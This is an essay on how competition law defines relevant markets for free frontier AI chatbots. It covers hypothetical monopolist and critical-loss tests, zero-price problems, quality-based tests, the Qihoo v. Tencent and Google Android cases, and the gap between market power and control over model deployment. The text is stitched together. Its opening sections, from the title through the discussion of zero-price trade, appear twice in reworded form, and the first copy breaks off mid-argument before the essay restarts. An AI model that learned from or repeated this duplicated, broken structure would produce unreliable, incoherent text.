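# Market definition for free frontier AI models: can competition law find who controls deployment?

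## How competition law draws a market, and why a price of zero stops its usual test

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rivals to fix prices and limits what a dominant company may do and which companies it may buy. Many of its rules apply only to a firm with market power, which is the ability to profitably raise prices or worsen terms for a lasting period. Courts can rarely observe market power directly, so they usually infer it from the firm's share of a relevant market, meaning the set of products and places within which firms compete closely enough to limit one another.

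The standard way to define such a market is to imagine a small price rise and ask how many customers would leave. This test works for cement but works badly for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because each has a free version. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, estimated from card payments by 174 million consumers that only about 2.9% of US consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Everyone else who uses a chatbot privately pays nothing, and most of the difficulties in this field result from that.

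### Why the market comes before the power

A market share is a fraction whose denominator is the relevant market, so the same company can have a large or small share depending on how the market is defined. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* give the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the shares, is 2,600 for this market, and the Department treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Suppose a judge decides that the market also includes a second group of products with equal total sales, spread over hundreds of tiny sellers. Each of the four shares halves and the index drops to about 650, so the market counts as unconcentrated even though the four firms are as strong as before.

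American law relies heavily on market share. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, has traced how the Supreme Court made the relevant market central to merger cases in the early 1960s. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Court held that a merger is unlawful if it gives one firm an "undue percentage share of the relevant market" and significantly raises concentration in that market, unless evidence clearly shows that harm is unlikely. If the court accepts the government's definition of the market, the government has therefore established much of its case.

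European officials put less weight on market definition, at least on paper. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024), the guidance it follows in EU cases, describes market definition as an "intermediate tool" for identifying the "effective and immediate" constraints on a firm. When officials later assess competition as a whole, they also consider weaker constraints, such as a rival that might enter in a few years. The Commission usually doesn't define a market in cartel cases, and it can leave the boundary open if the result would be the same under every plausible market. It also warns against using "market" in the business sense, because a company may describe itself as competing in a global market even if customers in Europe don't treat all the global sellers as substitutes.

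### The hypothetical monopolist

Defining a market requires a rule for which products to include. In the 1970s the legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner described a market as any group of firms that would have market power if they acted as one. They judged how much power should cause concern by the price rise a monopolist would impose, and considered 1% too slight, 5% probably enough, and 10% clearly more than enough. A 1978 report to Congress on the coal industry was apparently the first to use the words "hypothetical monopolist", according to Gregory Werden's history of the test, published by the U.S. Department of Justice.

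Four years later the Department made the idea its working method. An official starts with a merging firm's product and adds whatever its customers regard as good substitutes at current prices, which gives a provisional market. The official then imagines a lasting 5% rise in the price of everything in that market and asks how many buyers would switch to something outside it within a year. If enough would switch to make the rise unprofitable, the market is too small, so the official adds the products those buyers would switch to and repeats the test. The process ends when a single seller of everything in the market could profit from the rise.

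The hypothetical change is a small but significant and non-transitory increase in price (SSNIP), which the European Commission normally sets at 5 to 10%. The same procedure, applied to places instead of products, sets the market's geographic boundary. Under the 1982 Guidelines, the market also includes firms that could easily switch existing facilities to the product within six months of such an increase, but not firms that would have to build new facilities.

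How many departures are too many? A short piece of algebra, critical loss, gives the threshold. Let X be the price rise and M the margin (price minus the cost of serving one more customer), both as shares of the original price. Before the rise each customer contributes M, and afterwards X + M. If a share L of customers leaves, profit becomes (1 − L)(X + M). Setting that equal to the old profit, M, gives

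L = X / (X + M).

Suppose a chatbot subscription has a price of $20 a month and a 60% margin, so each subscriber costs $8 to serve and brings in $12 of profit. A 5% price rise, to $21, increases that profit to $13. A thousand subscribers yielded $12,000 before the rise, and just over 923 yield the same after it. The rise is therefore profitable if fewer than 7.7% of subscribers leave, which is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60).

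With a margin of 20% the threshold would be 20%, so it takes fewer departures to make a price rise unprofitable when margins are high. Companies that want a wide market often cite this, but the argument is weaker than it looks because a high margin is also a sign that customers are not very sensitive to price. A company that could easily gain customers by cutting its price would not keep a 60% margin. In the textbook case, a firm that has chosen its most profitable price at that margin would lose about 8.3% of its customers from a 5% rise, which is slightly too many for the rise to be profitable for the firm alone. But a monopolist who owned several chatbots would keep the subscribers who moved from one of them to another. If only a tenth of the leavers did so, the loss would fall to about 7.5% and the rise would be profitable. The result therefore depends heavily on diversion, meaning where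 people go when they leave, which can't be worked out from the number of leavers alone.

### What zero does to the arithmetic

The test does not work when the price is zero. Five per cent of zero is zero, so the hypothetical increase leaves the price unchanged, while any positive price, even a cent, is an infinite percentage increase. The margin, M, is a share of price, so calculating it would mean dividing by zero. M is therefore undefined, and so is the formula that uses it.

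Measuring the price increase in dollars, for example by charging free users $1 a month, does not fix the test. Suppose each free user costs 50 cents a month to serve and brings in nothing. The dollar version of the formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.5), or 200%. The charge would be profitable even if every user left, because the company was losing money on all of them. By that standard, any free, loss-making chatbot is a market of its own, even one its users would readily give up.

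People also treat zero as a special price. In *Zero as a Special Price* (2007), Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely offered people a fine chocolate and an ordinary one, then cut both prices by the same small amount so that the ordinary one became free. Demand shifted towards the free chocolate, although the price difference stayed the same. A chatbot that began to charge a dollar might lose many users for the same reason, and their departure would be better evidence of their dislike of paying than of how well the alternatives suit them.

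The repair in dollars went wrong partly because it assumed that a free user is worth nothing to the company, when somebody usually pays for the service. An advertising-funded service is two-sided because it serves users and sells advertisers access to them. The two sides affect each other, so if users leave, advertisers pay less. A proper critical loss for the free side would have to count that lost advertising revenue as part of the margin. The European Commission accepts that these effects make the price test harder to apply, and it may define either one market for the whole platform or a separate market for each side. The Commission treated online recruitment as a single market covering job seekers and recruiters when Microsoft bought LinkedIn, but split Mastercard's card business into two markets. The US Supreme Court defined a single market for credit cards in *Ohio v. American Express*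 (2018).

Chatbots only partly fit this pattern. Paying subscribers or investors may cover the cost of free users, as advertisers do elsewhere, but a subscriber gains little from the presence of free users, while an advertiser pays to reach them.

The usual test can also mislead when a firm already charges a monopoly price. In 1956 the Supreme Court cleared du Pont, which made about three quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, of monopolising it. The Court reasoned that buyers could switch to other flexible wrapping materials, and cellophane made up less than a fifth of all such materials. Critics objected that the price of cellophane might already have been a monopoly price. Every monopolist raises its price until going further would lose too many customers, so a test that starts from that price will always point to a wider market. This error is called the cellophane fallacy.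 It does little harm in merger cases, where officials ask whether competition will get worse than it is now, but it can defeat a case about power that a firm already has. To avoid it, the Commission starts from the price that would hold under more effective competition, or relies on other evidence.

The cellophane fallacy also applies to free products. If one company already dominates, today's quality may be the poor quality that a monopolist chooses, and making it any worse would drive users away. A price of zero might also be above the competitive level, since the Commission notes that some platforms attract users with a negative price, in effect paying them to join.

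### Worse terms in place of a higher price

Because the usual price increase does not work for a free product, economists and officials have looked for something else the test could worsen. In an SSNDQ, a small but significant and non-transitory decrease in quality, the imagined monopolist makes the product worse, for example with slower or less accurate answers. In an SSNIC, a small but significant and non-transitory increase in cost, it raises a non-monetary cost by showing users more advertising or collecting more of their personal data. The two overlap, since extra advertising also makes a product worse. Both keep the rest of the test, which asks whether enough users would leave to make the change unprofitable.

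US and European officials have both allowed for this. The US agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines extend the SSNIP to cover an increase in price "or other worsening of terms". ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, has explained this change as part of a wider shift toward non-price competition. The agencies also present the hypothetical monopolist test as only one of several ways to establish a market, alongside direct evidence of market power and practical signs such as a product's distinct uses and customers. Andrew Ferguson, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced in February 2025 that the Guidelines remained in effect under the new administration, a decision that Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* criticized. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported that by January 2026 the FTC was using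 them for mergers involving AI, and that one of its lawyers found them helpful because the field is so volatile.

The European Commission is more explicit about free products, stating that a price of zero does not mean there is no relevant market. It looks at what the product does, what people use it for, past or likely switching, and obstacles to switching such as poor data portability. It may also ask how users would respond to a small but significant non-transitory decrease in quality (SSNDQ). The Commission says it uses this test as a frame for qualitative judgement and does not usually ask whether the decrease would be profitable. In a case about Google's Android phone software, European judges approved this approach without requiring a precise measure of quality.

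In the price test, the official uses profit to decide when to stop adding products. Without it, nobody can calculate a critical loss, and whether 5% or 15% of users leaving is "too many" becomes a matter of impression. The Commission says that the price test, too, serves in most of its cases only as a way to organise other evidence. A chatbot may be easier to assess than most free products, since developers already measure answer quality and usage limits, but somebody still has to put a monetary value on a drop in answer quality.

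### Do free users buy anything?

All this assumes that antitrust law covers free services. Companies have argued that it does not, because without a price there is no trade and therefore no market. In the fullest reply, *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets*, the legal scholar John Newman (2015) separated customers' costs into those that send a signal to the market, as prices do, and those that do not. He found signalling costs in many services with no price, and concluded that dealings at a price of zero are "trade" under the Sherman and Clayton Acts, the main US antitrust statutes. In a companion article, he described how customers give their attention and personal information in place of money. Contract law lends his position some support, since several courts have accepted information and attention as consideration, the thing of value that each side must give for a contract to be binding.

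Raskovich and Yun (2022), in *Zero-Price Platform Services*, object to the economics. They agree that there is no such thing as a free lunch, in that somebody always bears the cost. But that need not be the person who eats, as when a friend buys you lunch.

I find that both can be right, because they answer different questions.

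## How competition law draws a market, and why a price of zero stops its usual test

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rivals to fix prices and limits what a dominant company may do and which companies it may buy. Many of its rules apply only to a firm with market power, which is the ability to profitably raise prices or worsen terms for a lasting period. Courts can rarely observe this power directly, so they usually infer it from the firm's share of a relevant market, meaning the products and places in which firms compete closely enough to limit one another's market power.

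The standard way to define a market is to imagine a small price rise and ask how many customers would leave. This test works for cement but works badly for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because each has a free version. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, estimated from card payments by 174 million consumers that only about 2.9% of US consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Most other people who use a chatbot in private life pay nothing for it.

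### Why the market comes before the power

A market share is a fraction whose denominator is the relevant market, so the same company can look large or small depending on how that market is defined. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* give the example of a market split among four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares, is 2,600, and the Department treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If a judge decides that the market also includes a second group of products with equal total sales, spread over hundreds of tiny sellers, each of the four shares halves and the index drops to about 650. The market then counts as unconcentrated, even though the four firms are as strong as they were before.

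American courts rely heavily on that fraction. The Supreme Court made the relevant market central to merger cases in the early 1960s, according to the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Court held that a merger is unlawful if it gives one firm an "undue percentage share of the relevant market" and significantly raises concentration there, unless evidence clearly shows that harm is unlikely. If a court accepts the government's definition of the market, the government has therefore established much of its case.

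The European Commission puts less weight on market definition, at least in its written guidance. The *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024), which the Commission follows in EU cases, calls market definition an "intermediate tool" for identifying the "effective and immediate" constraints on a firm. Officials consider weaker constraints, such as a rival that might enter in a few years, when they later assess competition as a whole. The Commission usually doesn't define a market in cartel cases, and it can leave the boundary open if the result would be the same under every plausible market. It also warns against using "market" in the business sense, because a company's claim to compete in a global market does not show that customers in Europe treat all the global sellers as substitutes.

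### The hypothetical monopolist

Some rule has to decide which products belong in a market. In the 1970s the legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner described a market as any firm or group of firms that would have market power if they acted as one. They measured that power by the price rise a monopolist would impose, and judged 1% too slight to worry about, 5% probably enough, and 10% clearly more than enough. In a history of the test published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Gregory Werden traced the term "hypothetical monopolist" to a 1978 report to Congress on the coal industry.

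Four years after that report, the Department adopted the idea as its working method. An official starts with a merging firm's product and adds whatever its customers regard as good substitutes at current prices. This group is the provisional market. The official then asks how many buyers would switch to something outside the group within a year if the price of everything in it rose by 5% and stayed there. If enough would switch to make the rise unprofitable, the group is too small, so the official adds the products they would switch to and repeats the test. The official stops when a single seller of the whole group could profit from the rise.

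The imagined price change is called a SSNIP, a small but significant and non-transitory increase in price, which the European Commission normally sets at 5 to 10%. The same procedure sets the market's geographic boundary, comparing places instead of products. Under the 1982 Guidelines, officials also include firms that could easily switch existing facilities to making the product within six months of such a rise, but not firms that would have to build new facilities.

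How many departures are too many? A short piece of algebra gives the threshold, which economists call the critical loss. Let X be the price rise and M the margin (price minus the cost of serving one more customer), both as shares of the original price. Before the rise each customer contributes M, and afterwards X + M. If a share L of customers leaves, profit becomes (1 − L)(X + M). Setting that equal to the old profit, M, gives

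L = X / (X + M).

Suppose a chatbot subscription sells for $20 a month and each subscriber costs $8 to serve, leaving a margin of $12, or 60%. A 5% rise takes the price to $21 and the margin to $13. A thousand subscribers yielded $12,000 before the rise, and just over 923 yield the same after it. The rise is therefore profitable if fewer than 7.7% of subscribers leave, which is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60).

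With a margin of 20% the threshold would be 20%, so a price rise on a high-margin product becomes unprofitable after fewer departures. Companies that want a wide market like to point this out, but their argument is weakened because a high margin is also a sign that customers are not very sensitive to price. A company that could easily gain customers by cutting its price would not keep a 60% margin. In the textbook case, a firm that has chosen its most profitable price at that margin would lose about 8.3% of its customers from a 5% rise, which is slightly too many for the rise to be profitable for that firm alone. But a monopolist who owned several chatbots would keep the subscribers who moved from one of them to another. If only a tenth of the leavers did so, the loss would fall to about 7.5% and the rise would be profitable. The result therefore depends heavily on diversion, meaning where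 people go when they leave, which a count of leavers does not show.

### What zero does to the arithmetic

The test fails at its first step when the price is zero. Five per cent of zero is zero, so the hypothetical increase changes nothing, and raising the price to even one cent would be an infinite percentage increase. The formula cannot be used either, because M is the margin as a share of price, and calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

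Measuring the price increase in dollars instead of percentages doesn't fix the test when a company loses money on its free users. Suppose each free user costs 50 cents a month to serve and brings in nothing, and the company starts charging $1 a month. The dollar version of the formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.5), or 200%. The charge leaves the company better off even if every user leaves, because it was losing money on all of them. By that standard, any free, loss-making chatbot is a market of its own, even if its users have good substitutes.

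People also treat zero as a special price. In *Zero as a Special Price* (2007), Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely offered people a fine chocolate and an ordinary one, then cut both prices by the same small amount so that the ordinary one became free. Demand shifted towards the free chocolate, even though the price difference was unchanged. A chatbot that began charging a dollar might lose many users for the same reason, and their leaving would be better evidence of their dislike of paying than of how well the alternatives suit them.

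The repair in dollars went wrong partly because it assumed that a free user is worth nothing to the company, when usually somebody else pays. An advertising-funded service is two-sided because it serves users and sells advertisers access to them. Changes on one side affect the other, so if users leave, advertisers pay less. A proper critical loss for the free side would have to count that lost advertising revenue as part of the margin. The European Commission accepts that these effects make the price test harder to apply, and it may define either one market for the whole platform or a separate market for each side. It defined a single market for online recruitment, covering job seekers and recruiters, when Microsoft bought LinkedIn, but two separate markets for payment cards when it investigated Mastercard. The US Supreme Court defined a single market for credit cards in *Ohio v. American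 Express* (2018).

Chatbots only partly fit this pattern. When paying subscribers or investors cover the cost of free users, they subsidise those users as advertisers would. But a subscriber gains little from the presence of free users, which is what an advertiser pays for.

The usual test can also mislead when a firm already charges a monopoly price. In 1956 the Supreme Court cleared du Pont, which made about three quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, of monopolising it. The Court reasoned that buyers could switch to other flexible wrapping materials, and cellophane made up less than a fifth of all such materials. Critics objected that the price might already have been a monopoly price. A monopolist raises its price until a further rise would lose too many customers, so a test that starts from that price will always lead to a wider market. Lawyers now call this error the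 cellophane fallacy. It does little harm in merger cases, where officials ask whether things will get worse than they are, but it can defeat a case about power that a firm already has. The Commission therefore starts from the price that would hold under more effective competition, or relies on other evidence.

The fallacy also applies to free products. If one company already dominates, it may have let quality fall so far that any further decline would drive users away. Even a price of zero might be too high, because the Commission notes that some platforms attract users with a negative price, in effect paying them to join.

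### Worse terms in place of a higher price

Since the test can't use a price increase when the product is free, economists and officials have looked for other ways to make the offer worse. In an SSNDQ, a small but significant and non-transitory decrease in quality, the imagined monopolist makes the product worse, for example with slower or less accurate answers. In an SSNIC, a small but significant and non-transitory increase in non-monetary cost, users see more advertising or hand over more personal data. The two overlap, since extra advertising also makes a product worse. In principle the rest of the test is unchanged, and officials still assess who would leave and whether the change would be profitable despite those losses.

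Officials in the US and Europe have made room for this. The US agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines extended the SSNIP to cover an increase in price "or other worsening of terms", as explained in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy. The Guidelines also present the hypothetical monopolist test as only one of several ways to establish a market, along with direct evidence of market power and practical signs such as a product's distinct uses and customers. In February 2025, after the change of administration, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced that the Guidelines remained in effect. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* called this a mistake because the Guidelines rely so much on market shares. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported that by January 2026 the FTC was using them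 for mergers that involve AI, and that one of its lawyers found them helpful because the field is so volatile.

The European Commission is more explicit about free products. It states that a product can have a relevant market even if its price is zero. To define that market, it looks at what the product does, what people use it for, past or likely switching, and obstacles to switching such as poor data portability. It may also ask how users would respond to a small but significant non-transitory decrease in quality (SSNDQ). The Commission says it uses this test as a frame for qualitative judgement and does not usually ask whether the drop in quality would be profitable. European judges approved this approach in a case about Google's Android phone software, without requiring a precise measure of quality.

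Officials applying the price test use profit to decide when to stop adding products to the market. Without a measure of profit, nobody can calculate a critical loss, and officials can judge only by impression whether 5% or 15% of users leaving is too many. The Commission concedes that in most of its cases even the price test serves only to organise other evidence. Chatbots may be easier to assess than most free products, since developers already measure answer quality and set usage limits, but somebody still has to put a monetary value on a worse answer.

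### Do free users buy anything?

All this assumes that antitrust law covers free services. Companies have argued that it does not, because without a price there is no trade and no market. Perhaps the fullest reply is the legal scholar John Newman's *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets* (2015), which separates customers' costs into those that send a signal to the market, as prices do, and those that do not. Newman found signalling costs in many services with no price, and concluded that dealings at a price of zero are "trade" within the meaning of the Sherman and Clayton Acts, the main US antitrust statutes. In a companion article, he described how customers often give their attention or personal information instead of money. Contract law lends this some support, since several courts have accepted information and attention as consideration, the thing of value that each side must give to make a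 contract binding.

Raskovich and Yun (2022), in *Zero-Price Platform Services*, object to the economics. They agree that there is no such thing as a free lunch, in that somebody always bears the cost, but that need not be the person who eats the lunch, since a friend may pay for it.

Their objection does not defeat the legal point, since a user can give up something of value without covering the whole cost of the service. It does weaken the habit of treating data and attention as a hidden price. Each chatbot answer uses computing power, so a heavy free user may well cost the developer more than that user's data will ever earn, with investors covering the difference. The value of what users give up is also hard to measure. Consumer research has found that what people say about the value of their data and attention is a poor guide to what they do, which is a problem for any SSNIC test that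 relies on questionnaires.

### Proving power without drawing a market

Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School argued in *Why (Ever) Define Markets?* (2010) that competition law should stop defining markets because the process is circular. To choose between a narrow market in which a company has an 80% share and a broad one in which it has 30%, an analyst must decide which share better reflects the company's power. That requires an estimate of the company's power, and defining the market adds nothing to that estimate. In the same year, Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro proposed a practical substitute for market definition in merger cases, based on how many customers the merging firms would otherwise take from each other and the margin on those sales.

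Courts have partly relaxed the requirement to define a market. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court accepted direct proof of harm to competition without a detailed market analysis, but in the American Express case the majority required a defined market for agreements between firms at different levels of supply. Replying to Kaplow in 2013, Werden argued that defining a market identifies the competitive process the plaintiff says was harmed, a reason that has little to do with market shares.

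The point has become practical with AI models. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, reviewed the available measures of market share: turnover, the volume of text that models process, downloads and web traffic. Data covering the whole market are hard to find, and the measures cannot be converted into one another. Thomas concludes that where shares do not work, defining the market, measuring it and judging market power become a single analysis of competition. This is close to the approach Kaplow wanted, but Thomas reaches it because data are lacking, and calls for more data, especially from surveys.

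Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, distrusts market shares even when they can be measured. Free products, low switching costs and multihoming (using several competing services at once) let shares shift abruptly, and he points to the rise of Grok and DeepSeek in AI. He also distrusts margins, because nobody has a workable way to include the fixed cost of developing a product that keeps changing. He does see promise in using quality reductions in place of price rises. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard of indices for market power, entry, innovation, market mobility, switching and access to strategic inputs, with weights that vary across technologies and over time. This seems a sensible way to monitor an industry, but it is harder to imagine a judge using it, because the verdict could depend on the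 weights.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Measurement is difficult partly because the developer, the company that trains the model, can let people use it in at least seven ways.

| Route | What the user gets | Is there a price to raise? | Who controls access and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
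| Free chat | The developer's own app or website | No | Developer |
| Subscription | The same, with higher limits or stronger models | Yes | Developer |
| API | A paid connection for other companies' software | Yes | Developer, then the customer within the developer's terms |
| Cloud resale | The model through a cloud company's platform | Yes | Developer and cloud company, by contract |
| Open weights | The model's trained parameters, to download and run | Often only for hosting | Whoever runs the model |
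| Restricted release | Access for organisations the developer picks | Sometimes | Developer |
| Internal use | Work for the developer's own staff and systems | No | Developer |

Thomas treats downloading a model and buying inference (having someone else run it and return the answers) as separate candidate markets. Free chat, subscriptions and the API may or may not be separate too, and the same model can belong to several candidate markets at once.

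Under the 1982 Guidelines, products that a firm makes and uses itself (the bottom row) belong in the market, because a higher price might lead the firm to sell them. But officials count only what the firm would probably sell within a year of a 5% price rise. A developer that keeps a model in-house for safety reasons, or to speed up its own research, would hardly start selling it because of a 5% rise, so the model would count for almost nothing. The European Commission usually bases market shares on sales to outsiders, which excludes internal use. It can include a product still in development in a market if it can tell what the product will compete with, but it has used this rule mostly for medicines.

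### Market power and power over deployment

The table's last column concerns power over deployment, which differs from the market power that competition law looks for. Power over deployment is the ability to decide whether a frontier model reaches users, which users it reaches, on what terms and with what safeguards. It matters for safety because whoever holds it can withhold a dangerous model or release it without protections. Market power concerns how much worse a firm can profitably make its offer when its customers have other options.

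A developer can control the deployment of its models while having little power over price. Egan and colleagues found that the major AI services keep only 20 to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next, and that consumers are highly sensitive to price and care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all. Such a company cannot raise its subscription price much. It can still train a model more capable than anything on sale and decide alone whether to release it publicly, offer it to a few firms or keep it to itself. Subscribers who object can cancel their $20 subscriptions, but the company still makes that decision.

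The reverse case is easiest to see with open weights. A cloud company might host an open-weight model that somebody else trained, for business customers who have built everything on its systems and could move only at great expense. If it raises the hosting fee by 10% and the customers stay and pay, it has market power over them. It can set rules for the copies on its own servers, but not for anyone who downloads the same weights and runs them on other hardware, with or without the safeguards.

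## Tencent's messenger and Google's Android: two cases that replaced price with quality

Two court cases about free products whose owners earned their money elsewhere gave the quality test its legal standing. China's Supreme People's Court endorsed the test in 2014 in a case about Tencent's messaging program, and the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, accepted it in 2022 in a case about Google's phone operating system, Android. Neither court fixed how large the imagined drop in quality should be. The Chinese court found that Tencent did not dominate its market despite having a share above 80%, while the General Court found that Google was dominant.

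### QQ or 360, but not both

Tencent and Qihoo 360 each attracted users with a free program and made money from advertising and paid extras. Tencent had the QQ instant messenger and Qihoo had antivirus software. In 2010 Qihoo brought out a tool that let people limit the advertisements QQ could display, as Charles River Associates' *Qihoo v. Tencent* (2015) recounts. (The firm, an economic consultancy, had assisted Qihoo in the appeal.)

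On 3 November 2010 Tencent told people to stop running QQ on any computer that had Qihoo's software installed. Tencent later said it was protecting itself from plug-ins that discredited and interfered with QQ, according to the lawyers Ning, Peng and colleagues. Chinese officials intervened, and the two programs worked together again the next day. Qihoo, which had lost around 10% of its users in 48 hours, gave up its advertising tool under the agreement the officials brokered.

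Qihoo sued in the Guangdong Higher People's Court, accusing Tencent of abusing a dominant position by forcing this choice and by bundling its own security software with QQ. Qihoo proposed defining the market as messaging programs for personal computers in mainland China that combined text, voice and video. Tencent proposed a far wider market, arguing that internet companies compete as whole platforms.

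The Guangdong court applied the standard price test to a product with no price and found a very wide market. The market included at least instant messaging, social networks and microblogs, and it was worldwide because foreign messengers served people in China and people abroad could use QQ. The court did not decide exactly where the market ended. In March 2013 it dismissed all of Qihoo's claims and ordered Qihoo to pay 790,000 yuan (about $129,000) in legal fees, as SHINE's *Qihoo's appeal over Tencent's monopolistic status rejected* reported.

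### The correction on appeal

In October 2014 the Supreme People's Court upheld the result but rejected most of the reasoning about the market. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, summarises the judgment in English in *Beijing Qihoo Technology Co., Ltd. v. Tencent Technology (Shenzhen) Company Limited*. The judges recognised that a percentage price increase does not work when the price is zero. They also objected to using a small charge, because it could drive away huge numbers of users and would change the business model. Including every product those users switched to would bring in poor substitutes for the free messenger and make the market too broad.

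The court kept the hypothetical monopolist test, which it called universally applicable, and said that the choice between testing a price rise and testing a drop in quality depends on the industry. A price rise suits similar goods that compete mainly on price, while a drop in quality works better where companies compete on quality, service and innovation. Because a drop in quality is hard to measure and the data are hard to get, the court allowed judges to use this version of the test for qualitative analysis.

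The reasoning for QQ was that if a monopolist of instant messaging let its quality slip, too few users would switch to mobile text messages, which cost money. Email was no substitute because it was not instant and did not show who was online. Social networks and microblogs were not substitutes either, because people used them to communicate openly with many others and used messengers for private conversation. Messengers without voice or video did belong in the market, because text was the most-used function for 93.2% of users. Tencent's platform theory did not hold for users, even if advertisers might not care which site carried their advertisements. Somebody who wants to read about a historical figure opens a search engine and would hardly think of using a messenger instead.

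The judges also narrowed the market from the whole world to mainland China. Foreign companies needed a Chinese joint-venture partner and a licence, and were unlikely to enter and grow large enough within about a year to restrain the domestic services. The final market was instant messaging on computers and phones in mainland China.

Very little of this came from the quality test, according to *Relevant Market Definition and Market Dominance Identification* by Huang and Han (2015), two of Tencent's lawyers. The court never formally ran a hypothetical monopolist test, they note, and referred to one only when it discussed text messages, email and geography. Otherwise it compared what the products did and what most people used them for. The judgment is good authority for using quality in place of price, but only a limited example of how to do so.

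### Above 80% and still not dominant

Qihoo had won most of the market definition it asked for. *Qihoo 360 v Tencent*, by Evans and Zhang, two economists who had advised Tencent, puts the company's share of that market above 80% on both computers and phones. In most competition cases, a share that high would nearly settle the matter.

The judges did not treat Tencent's high market share as proof of dominance. They called market share a "relatively crude and potentially misleading" indicator, since a company can have a high share because its product is better, or keep it only as long as nobody enters. They thought it was most likely to mislead online, where competition moves quickly and the edges of a market are unclear. Dozens of messengers were available, new ones kept appearing on phones, and many people used several at once. The court also reasoned that users were unwilling to pay anything,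 so Tencent could not control the price, let alone lower quality. The conclusion about quality is doubtful, because people who refuse to pay for a messenger may still put up with a worse one. That possibility was the reason for having a quality test.

Qihoo had also complained that the Guangdong court never clearly defined the market. The Supreme People's Court answered that a judge need not do so in every case about dominance, because market definition is only a tool for assessing a company's power and the effects of its conduct. If the market's boundary is unclear, direct evidence of harm to competition may be enough. Huang and Han read this narrowly, arguing that a plaintiff still has to prove a market and that the court itself went on to define one.

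In the month Tencent made people choose, MSN, Microsoft's rival messenger, gained 23 million users, and several other competitors were active. The judges regarded this direct evidence as strong proof that Tencent was not dominant. They also found that the episode had little effect on competition in security software, and counted that as a further sign.

The incompatibility was close to a real version of the quality test, because Tencent had made QQ worse for everyone who wanted to keep their antivirus program. But the court inferred too much from the 23 million figure, since people can install MSN without removing QQ. An economist working for Qihoo found no statistically significant change that month in Tencent's share or in its rivals' shares, and Charles River Associates objected that the court did not appear to consider this. Some rivals were also running promotions at the time, which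 could explain part of the growth. Unlike the court, the consultancy thought the episode pointed to dominance, because Tencent had cut QQ's quality substantially without losing customers.

That also goes too far. The quality test concerns a lasting decline, and this one ended within a day. Users who expected the dispute to end soon had little reason to move all their friends to another messenger. Steady shares in November 2010 are therefore weak evidence of what a year of incompatibility would have done, and they are about as consistent with a dominant Tencent as with a vulnerable one.

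Tencent decided overnight on what terms people could keep using QQ. Government officials pressured it into reversing the decision before the loss of users could have much effect. Tencent had this control over its users whether or not the court was right about its market power.

### Would a worse Android send people to Apple?

In 2005, Google bought the company that had created Android. The European Commission estimated that by July 2018 the system ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices in Europe and worldwide, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026). Google publishes the source code, and anyone may change it to make a separate version, called a fork. But a phone maker needs Google's agreement to install Google's own apps.

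Google attached conditions to that agreement. To get the Play Store, Google's app shop, manufacturers had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser and promise not to sell any device that ran an unapproved Android fork. In separate deals, Google shared advertising revenue with manufacturers and network operators that kept rival search services off an agreed range of devices. In July 2018 the Commission decided that Google had abused its dominant position through these restrictions and fined it €4.34 billion.

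The Commission defined four kinds of market: licensed mobile operating systems, Android app stores, general search and mobile browsers. The quality test mattered most for operating systems. Manufacturers paid nothing for Android itself, so there was no price to raise, and the main dispute was whether Apple's iOS constrained Google. Apple doesn't license iOS to other manufacturers, so Samsung could not have switched to it however bad Android became. Apple could put pressure on Google only indirectly, through phone buyers who chose an iPhone and app developers who followed them.

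The Commission therefore considered whether enough users and developers would leave to restrain Google if Android's quality declined, and concluded that they would not. Its reasons included switching costs and loyalty to a familiar system, according to *Google Android*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the later judgment. People also consider more than the operating system when they buy a phone, so a slightly worse Android might not change their choice. The Commission used this reasoning both to exclude iOS from the market and to show that Apple did not offset Google's power from outside it.

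Some of the evidence in the Android case concerned a past change in quality. Google argued that Android and iOS had improved in parallel, which suggested that they were competing. The General Court of the European Union (2022) disagreed, because Android had seven successive versions between 2008 and 2011 while iOS had only three. After 2011, Android's updates slowed to roughly Apple's pace. The Commission thought this was probably because Google had by then gained enough market power to go longer between versions and invest less in updates, and the court agreed that the slowdown pointed towards market power. The slowdown might also have had a cause unrelated to market power, since a young product often changes faster than a mature one.

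### The ruling on precision

Google challenged the test on two grounds. It said the Commission had contradicted itself by imagining that Google would degrade Android while also claiming that Google wanted Android on as many devices as possible. It also said the test was imprecise and that it did not know how the Commission had applied the test.

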